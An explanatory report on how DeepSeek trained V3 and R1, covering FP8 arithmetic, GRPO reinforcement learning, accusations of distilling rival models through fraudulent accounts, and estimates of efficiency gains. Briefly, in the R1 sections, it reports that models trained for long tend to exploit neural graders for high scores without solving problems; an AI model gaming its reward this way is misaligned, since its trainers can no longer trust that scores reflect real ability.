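DeepSeek's other large saving came from using 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8) in its arithmetic. The H800 can multiply these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and they take up less memory and bandwidth.

Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. The standard remedy is to multiply a whole matrix by one scaling factor, so that its largest value becomes 448. However, language models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest. If one value in a matrix is 5,000 and most are around 0.01, scaling the matrix to fit the largest value shrinks most of the others to about 0.0009. These round to zero, and most of the information in the matrix is lost.

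DeepSeek limited the damage from outliers by using many scaling factors. It divided each token's vector into tiles of 128 numbers and scaled each tile separately, so an outlier could reduce the precision of only the other 127 numbers in its tile. For the model's parameters, which vary less, it scaled blocks of 128 × 128 numbers.

Tiles are awkward because the backward pass needs a different grouping from the forward pass. DeepSeek therefore also tried square blocks for the gradients, the values the backward pass sends from layer to layer. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its training broke down. DeepSeek suspected that gradients differ so much between tokens that 128 tokens can't share one scaling factor.

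A second problem was that the H800 loses precision when it multiplies matrices in FP8. Each number in the result is the sum of thousands of products, and the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the partial sum to another part of the processor after every 128 products and added it to a total kept at 32 bits. The scaling factors can be applied in the same step. While one group of threads does this, another continues multiplying, so little time is lost. The weakness affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100, and is unrelated to the export rules.

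DeepSeek kept attention, the router, and the input and output tables at higher precision. It stored the master copy of the parameters at 32 bits so that rounding would not erase small updates.

In DeepSeek's trial runs of two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, the loss under FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss under 16-bit training, a difference DeepSeek considered within the normal randomness of training. Even if FP8 caused the whole difference, offsetting it would take only about 5% more compute under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law.

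These tests were much shorter than V3's run of 14.8 trillion tokens, and some problems with FP8 appear only late in training. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens and found instabilities that shorter experiments had missed. They traced these instabilities to SwiGLU, a component that V3 also uses, which slowly amplifies outliers. V3 itself is therefore the best evidence that DeepSeek's method works over a long run. DeepSeek reported that training recovered from any spikes in the loss and that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

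The time saved was probably well short of half, because the chips also spend time on communication, attention and converting numbers. DeepSeek gave no figure for V3, but others have measured the gain on their own models:

- NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* reports that FP8 made training steps 1.15 times as fast for a 355-billion-parameter model on more than 3,000 H100s.
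- *InfiR2* (2025) found up to 22% less training time, which is a speed-up of about 1.28 times.
- Fishman and colleagues measured about 1.34 times on Intel chips.

If V3's gain was in this range, 16-bit pre-training would have taken 3.1 to 3.6 million GPU hours instead of 2.66 million. At $2 an hour, FP8 would have saved DeepSeek roughly $0.8 million to $1.8 million. It may have saved more, since it also reduced the traffic to the experts.

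### Whether DeepSeek was first

The V3 report describes V3 as the first validation of FP8 training on an extremely large model. That claim is doubtful, because a year earlier, in November 2023, the American company Inflection AI announced in *Inflection-2* (2023) that it had trained a model in FP8 on 5,000 H100s. The training used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's compute. *FP8-LM* (2023) had already presented a system for FP8 training and measured its speed on a model with 175 billion parameters.

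Inflection AI did not explain its method or publish the size of its model, so other developers could learn little from it beyond the fact that FP8 training was possible. Zhao and colleagues later claimed more narrowly that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before V3. DeepSeek's contribution was to publish a method that worked at this scale, in enough detail for others to copy.

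### Which steps the export rules forced

The restriction on NVLink most clearly affected DeepSeek's decision not to use tensor parallelism in training. This method, which many laboratories use, splits each matrix multiplication across the chips in a server. The chips then have to exchange results in every layer, which requires a fast NVLink. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided the method because the H800's NVLink was too slow. Without it, each chip had to hold more data, so DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them.

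The Korean company SK Telecom also avoided tensor parallelism when it trained its A.X K1 model on H200s, which have full-speed NVLink, so this choice was not unique to restricted chips. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) explains that each chip had enough memory without it. An H800 has less memory than an H200, but so does an H100, which also has full-speed NVLink.

Most of DeepSeek's other work dealt with InfiniBand, which the rules had not slowed, or with arithmetic, where the H800 was as fast as the H100. Laboratories with better chips have used similar techniques. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 with DeepEP, the communication software that DeepSeek released. It trained its next model on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200s. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it still reserved 24 to 32 processors per chip for communication and trained in FP8, with a separate scaling factor for every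 32 numbers. Nvidia had built support for scaling in such small groups into the B200 generation, which suggests that it expected wide demand for the technique.

Moonshot AI provides a different kind of evidence, because it trained Kimi K2 on H800s too. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) shows that it did without three of DeepSeek's techniques:

- It put no limit on the number of servers per token. It had placed each layer's experts on only 16 chips, so no token could need more than two servers.
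- It rejected DualPipe, because a second set of parameters would have taken too much memory for a model with a trillion parameters. It hid the communication behind arithmetic under a version of the older 1F1B schedule instead.
- It stored some data in FP8 but did no arithmetic in it, because early experiments had suggested that this might make the model worse.

DeepSeek therefore had more than one way to train a large mixture-of-experts model on the H800. Both companies needed to overlap communication with computation, as would a company using H100s. The export rules made DeepSeek's engineering somewhat harder, but they explain only a small part of it.

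Slow links are a bigger handicap when a model is generating text, which it also does during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. Over InfiniBand, each of its 61 layers takes at least 242 microseconds, so the model can write at most 67 tokens per second for each user. The limit is about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with links of 900 GB/s. Real systems would be slower than these limits, and a cluster of H100s connected by InfiniBand would face the same limit as DeepSeek's. But the gap shows how much a company could gain from newer systems that connect many more chips at high speed.

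DeepSeek removed the four-server limit in V4, which suggests that it had accepted the limit to save bandwidth, not to improve the model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication now takes less time than computation in each mixture-of-experts layer. The new software divides the experts into small groups, and the chips start calculating as soon as the tokens for one group have arrived, while the tokens for the next are still travelling. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made text generation 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that didn't combine communication and computation.

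DeepSeek also worked out how much bandwidth such a system needs. For each expert a token visits, the chip does 6 × h × d operations, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the width of the expert. The links carry 3 × h bytes, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, so the chip does 2 × d operations per byte. V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, which gives 6,144 operations per byte. Once the links can carry a byte in the time the chip takes to do that many operations, extra bandwidth brings little benefit. V3's experts were only 2,048 wide, which gives 4,096 operations per byte, so wider experts are probably one reason V4 could manage without the limit.

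## How R1 was trained to reason, and the dispute over copying rival models

The reasoning stage made up only about 5% of R1's training cost but accounts for most of the difference between V3 and a model that could compete with o1. According to DeepSeek, R1 learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and several US government agencies accuse DeepSeek of also training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, other companies paid for part of DeepSeek's apparent saving.

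### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It had introduced the algorithm a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

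Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore have a large effect on the model. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

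The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network called the value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. PPO uses this prediction to measure whether the answer did better or worse than expected. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also unreliable for long reasoning, because the model being trained may correct a mistake partway through. GRPO removes the value model and compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

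GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on mathematics problems using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after DeepSeek tuned one of them.

The algorithm also limits how far each update can move the model. It maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D.

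Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training gains nothing by making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as probable in one round. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

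DeepSeek kept both limits loose for R1. In the first round of reinforcement learning, it set ε to 10 and β to 0.001, and it replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. PPO usually applies the penalty for drifting from the reference copy at every token, so the total penalty can be larger for a long answer than for a short one. DeepSeek thought this could stop a model from learning to reason at length.

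### R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the V3 base model. It gave the model no worked examples, only an instruction to write out its reasoning and then the answer.

DeepSeek used simple rules to set the rewards. For example, a correct answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earned a second reward for clearly marking where its reasoning began and ended. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to grade reasoning, because a model trained for a long time tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

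In each training step, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The answers also grew much longer during training, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and answer lengths and scores both jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more compute on each question.

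GRPO had produced much smaller gains before. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. But that model could write only 1,024 tokens per answer and started out far weaker than V3.

Epoch AI thought most of the difficulty in making R1 lay in the base model, because reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already solves some of the problems. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and learn from the group of answers. If the model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to about 15%, so about 85% of groups contain no correct answer to learn from. These figures are only illustrative, because real problems vary in difficulty.

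### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek made R1 from the V3 base model in four further stages:

1. **Starter data.** DeepSeek collected correct answers from R1-Zero to thousands of questions. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, V3 used these as examples to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate them.
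2. **Reinforcement learning.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The extra reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems but easier to read.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.** The model from the second stage answered many questions several times, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, partly from V3's post-training data. It then trained the V3 base model again on the whole set.
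4. **Final reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek combined the rules for reasoning problems with neural graders for helpfulness and safety. It used the helpfulness grader only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit it in longer training.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Starter data | First RL | 800,000 samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
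| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 was hardly better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics and worse at graduate-level science. It was much better in programming contests, and its largest gains by far were in following instructions and giving answers that people like. Most of R1's mathematical ability was thus already present in R1-Zero, which had practised without examples to copy.

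The third stage also shows how little compute imitation takes. The 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek trained on them twice. By the standard formula, that takes about 1.9e21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. This training raised the base model's AIME score to 78.1% before the model had any reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI thought this might explain why OpenAI wants to keep its models' reasoning secret.

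### What R1 added to o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training data, and showed users only summaries of the reasoning. DeepSeek therefore knew the general approach worked, which must have saved it some searching, but had to work out its own method.

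R1's main contribution was to show publicly that a strong base model can learn to reason from rewards for correct final answers, without human examples or a grader for each step. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had already done the same thing. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

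### Practice or imitation for a smaller model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason the way R1-Zero had. It started with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba, and made two reasoning models from it. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other only imitated R1's 800,000 samples, a process called distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. DeepSeek published these results with R1 in January 2025:

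| Benchmark | 32B with reinforcement learning | 32B distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test and needed far less computation. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more efficient way to train small models, but that surpassing today's best models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This was a single run with one set of methods, so better methods might have narrowed the gap.

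The distilled model was cheap to train only because R1 already existed, so its true cost includes some of the cost of the 2.93 million GPU hours that went into R1.

The experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the base model. After about the same number of training steps, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 47.0%. Surprisingly, R1-Zero's stronger base model, V3, may have taken slightly less compute to train. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, it took about 3.5e24 FLOP, compared with 3.3e24 for V3.

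V3 had about 20 times as many parameters in total, but its mixture of experts kept the compute needed to use them low. The comparison is therefore some evidence that DeepSeek's design helped, though differences in the training text may also have mattered. It is weaker evidence that good reasoning requires more compute.

### The accusations

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, the press reported that OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" for this. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programs send requests to its models. OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

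During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the revised paper, DeepSeek added that it had pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training.

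Sun found the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought DeepSeek probably didn't need them, because other labs had tried the method and got very good results from reinforcement learning alone.

The accusations became more detailed in 2026. In a memo sent to the US House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models to train R1's successor, and of using new methods to avoid detection. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported on it.

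Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first figures. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek was responsible for more than 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%. Anthropic used data about the requests to link DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company.

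In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, acting as the grader that reinforcement learning needs. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid subjects that China censors.

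The US government went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train both V3 and R1, which directly contradicts DeepSeek's account.

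Anthropic published new figures that month, which EconoTimes summarised in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, about 80 times the total it had reported in February.

DeepSeek has not publicly answered the 2026 accusations in the same detail. None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story, and none of the six named in September responded to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond, calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

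Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and that labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling those models without permission, through fake accounts.

Similar disputes involve other Chinese companies. In July 2026, researchers objected that US officials had offered no evidence that Moonshot AI distilled its Kimi K3 model from American ones (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

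### How much the accusations explain

OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in their accusations because they compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls. Outsiders can't fully check either side because the American companies hold the request logs and DeepSeek hasn't published its training data. Still, Anthropic's account is specific, and it would be surprising if DeepSeek had never used a rival's outputs.

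It is much less clear that they mattered for V3 and R1. Anthropic's February report gives no dates for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, so they may have come after both models. The 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 came too late even for V4, though they could have helped with V4.1-Flash. OpenAI's February memo also concerned later models. Only the suspicions of January 2025 and the agencies' advisory are directly about V3 and R1.

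If DeepSeek did use outputs from American models for R1, they most likely helped with the starter data, the 800,000 samples or the grading of general answers. R1-Zero used none of these and nearly equalled R1 in mathematics, which suggests that copying added little to R1's mathematical ability. This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero, which the successful replications make more believable. Copying could better explain R1's large gains in following instructions and writing answers that people like.

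DeepSeek's denial is also limited to OpenAI's reasoning examples and V3's pre-training. It does not cover V3's post-training data, which supplied some of the 200,000 general samples used for R1. According to the V3 report, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote the answers for that kind of data and people checked them, but no outsider has confirmed this.

Anthropic's 150,000 exchanges would be tiny beside the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's pre-training, but they equal nearly a fifth of the samples in R1's main fine-tuning set and far exceed its starter data. The size of the copied datasets doesn't show how much they improved a model, and no published figure measures this.

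### What each kind of borrowing would mean

Deliberate distillation would most weaken the case for independent progress. The Next Web noted the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of distilled data. Buying the data would add little to that figure, since a dataset as large as R1's 800,000 samples would cost about $260,000 at o1's price of $60 per million tokens. The much larger omission would be what OpenAI or Anthropic had spent to create the model that produced the data.

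DeepSeek's benchmark scores would then partly reflect its rivals' investment, and its progress would depend on continued access to their models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

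Even if it were proven that DeepSeek distilled rival models, much of its saving in pre-training would still have other causes. Billions of copied tokens would be a very small share of the 14.8 trillion used in pre-training, and they wouldn't reduce the arithmetic needed for each token. DeepSeek's tests of its mixture of experts compared models trained on the same text, so copied text can't explain the differences between them.

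Incidental contamination, meaning AI-written text that a company collects along with the rest of the web, is a weaker objection because nearly every laboratory, including those in America, trains on the same web. But it gives an advantage to whoever trains later. By 2024 the web contained many answers from models that were expensive to build, and DeepSeek could train V3 on them for free. Part of V3's lead over older models with similar compute may therefore come from better text rather than better algorithms. DeepSeek has not said what share of its data was AI-written, so nobody can yet estimate the effect.

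DeepSeek's use of published research weakens the claim that a shortage of chips produced the ideas behind V3 and R1, though it doesn't count against the company's independence. Google, which had plenty of compute, developed the mixture-of-experts models that DeepSeek refined, and OpenAI developed PPO, the starting point for GRPO. DeepSeek has in turn published R1's method, which laboratories with far more chips can now use.

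## How large the efficiency gain was, and whether it was ahead of trend

Copied text can explain only a small part of V3's saving in pre-training. The rest came from better methods, and outsiders have estimated its size by comparing V3 with models that reached similar scores. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so one that costs a fifth as much as last year's best may be a breakthrough or just what any good laboratory could have built by then.

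### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a better method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance:

gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs half as much, the gain is 2.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency gain as a function, f(C), of the old method's training compute, C, because the gain can differ between small and large models. Training with the new method on C ÷ f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. A single figure, such as "11 times", is the value of f at one value of C.

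The figure also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture of experts is about twice as efficient as a dense Transformer. By that comparison, a company that keeps using mixtures of experts makes no further progress. Compared with the recurrent networks that preceded the Transformer, the same series of models would seem to improve by about 63% a year.

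### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published that model's training figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the number of parameters and tokens and the total compute. The GPU hours come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure reproduces in *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
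| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU hours, all stages | 30.84 million | 2.79 million | 11.1 |
| FLOP per GPU hour | 1.23e18 | 1.18e18 | 1.04 |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses the ratio of GPU hours as a rough estimate of V3's gain over Llama. The ratio of FLOPs is almost the same, because each chip did about 1.2e18 FLOP per hour in both runs. V3 took fewer GPU hours because it needed fewer operations, and nearly all of that difference comes from its having fewer active parameters.

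The equal speeds are a little surprising, because V3's chips mostly used 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic Llama's chips used. But V3 is a mixture of experts, which spends more time on communication and other overheads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a utilisation of 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak, and V3's was about 39% by the same measure. FP8 therefore roughly made up for the overhead of the experts, with no net gain in speed over Llama.

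The Llama figures are consistent with each other. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta reports. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta measured on each of 16,384 chips, this takes 26.3 million GPU hours. The other 4.5 million hours presumably went to later training stages and to interruptions such as chip faults. Dividing 26.3 million by the 2.66 million hours of V3's pre-training gives a ratio of 9.9, so the result does not depend much on which stages are included.

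Press concluded from a similar calculation that V3 follows the established scaling laws. But his formulas predict how much a model of a given size costs to train, not how well it will perform. The ratio of 11 is a compute-equivalent gain only if the two models performed equally well.

### Why 11 is not a clean measure

DeepSeek tested the base models, before any post-training, under the same conditions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also includes Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from Alibaba. If Alibaba trained the 72B model on all 18 trillion tokens it reported for the series, training took about 7.8e24 FLOP.

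| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 3.8e25 | up to 7.8e24 | 3.3e24 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.7 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |

V3 was clearly better than Llama at exams, mathematics and code, about equal at recalling facts, and worse at reading comprehension. It was also very slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which is what scaling laws describe.

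The difference on the Pile is only 1.1%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, Llama could have matched V3's loss with about 3.0e25 FLOP, which makes V3's efficiency gain about ninefold. DeepMind's later Chinchilla law assumes that some loss always remains because text is not fully predictable. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of that law, a dense model would need only about 1.45e25 FLOP to match V3, which reduces the gain to between four and five times.

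Exam scores give a much higher figure. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. After a correction for guessing, V3 leads Llama by 0.52 in log-odds, which would normally take about 4.6 times as much compute. V3 also used less than a tenth of Llama's compute, so its efficiency gain on this test is about 50-fold.

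By the same conversion, Qwen2.5 72B, which is dense like Llama, has a gain of about 10 over Llama on MMLU-Pro. Much of V3's advantage over Llama on exams therefore did not require a mixture of experts. Qwen was also far worse than Llama at predicting the Pile, which suggests that Alibaba chose its training text to suit exams and mathematics. The range from 4 to 50 thus comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as equal performance, and 11 is a convenient figure within that range.

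Training on text that resembles a test can raise a model's scores without making it better in general. Meta found that adding the GSM8K and MATH training questions late in pre-training raised its 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24% and 6.4%, but did almost nothing for its 405-billion-parameter model. Meta then kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of this last phase of training. DeepSeek's choice of text could have affected V3's scores too, but nobody outside the company can say how much. As Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, DeepSeek described V3's training tokens as "high-quality and diverse" and documented little else about them.

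Part of the factor of 11 comes from Meta's choice of a dense model for Llama. Mixtures of experts were already well known, but Meta wanted the most stable training possible. Meta did choose a sensible size, since its own scaling experiments had put the optimum for its compute budget at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, very close to what it used.

Epoch AI preferred a comparison with Llama 3 70B, which is much closer to V3 in compute. Llama 3 70B took about twice as many FLOPs as V3, and Epoch AI judged that it performed significantly worse. V3's efficiency gain over it must therefore be more than twofold, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. The comparison also slightly favors DeepSeek, because Meta deliberately trained its smaller models on far more text than was optimal for the compute, to get models that were cheaper to run. With the same FLOPs, Meta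 could have made a somewhat better model by training a larger one on less text.

### Breaking the gain into parts

Taking the FLOP ratio of 11.5 at face value, one can try to divide it between the mixture of experts and everything else. The published estimates for the experts vary so widely that the remainder could be large or small:

| Gain from the mixture of experts | Basis | Left for everything else |
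|---|---|---|
| 2 | Upper estimate from the literature (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.8 |
| 2.5 | DeepSeek's comparison at 16 billion parameters, on the same text | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | DeepSeek's early test at 145 billion parameters | 3.3 |
| 7 | Google's Switch Transformer (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1.6 |

Sanderson and colleagues consider the figure of 7 more reliable than the Llama comparison, since Google's two models did the same amount of arithmetic per token. But the dense model in that experiment had only about 200 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues looked at several later comparisons and settled on a figure of 2, partly because some of the studies with larger gains had not controlled for compute. DeepSeek's own figures fall between 2 and 7 and are for the design that V3 uses, so they are probably the best guide. After accounting for this gain, a factor of 3 to 5 remains to be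 explained.

Better training text is the most likely source of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, though the developers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment that compared the effect of changing the model from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the effect of changing the training text from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, while UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text that improves models. Better data accounted for most of the measured progress, but according to the podcast, it would be naive to conclude that work on models had mattered much less.

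DeepSeek's smaller changes can't account for the gap. Its new balancing method was equivalent to perhaps 13% more compute, and the benefit of multi-token prediction is uncertain. FP8 reduces the time an operation takes, not the number of operations, so it doesn't belong in a breakdown of FLOPs.

Another problem with any such breakdown is that gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The newer way of marking word positions, for example, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. They then compared the complete modern model with a recurrent network from before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

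A second test gave the same pattern. Multiplying the separate efficiency gains from four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gives 3.55 times, but together the changes gave only 1.33 times. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the combined gain to 2.7 times, which is still below the product. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern model likewise exaggerates how much that component contributed.

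These models were tiny, so the experiment gives no correction factor for V3. It still means that the last column of the table does not measure data quality. Suppose the experts alone multiply efficiency by 3.5 and better text alone multiplies it by 3. The product, 10.5, seems to explain almost all of V3's gain. But the two together might multiply efficiency by only 6 or 7, and other improvements would then have to account for the rest.

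### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei accepted that V3 was cheap but argued that its cost was about what the existing trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling by a factor of about 4 each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He thought V3 was weaker than those models by about a factor of 2 in compute, which he called generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors, he concluded that a training cost about 8 times lower than theirs would have been "totally normal".

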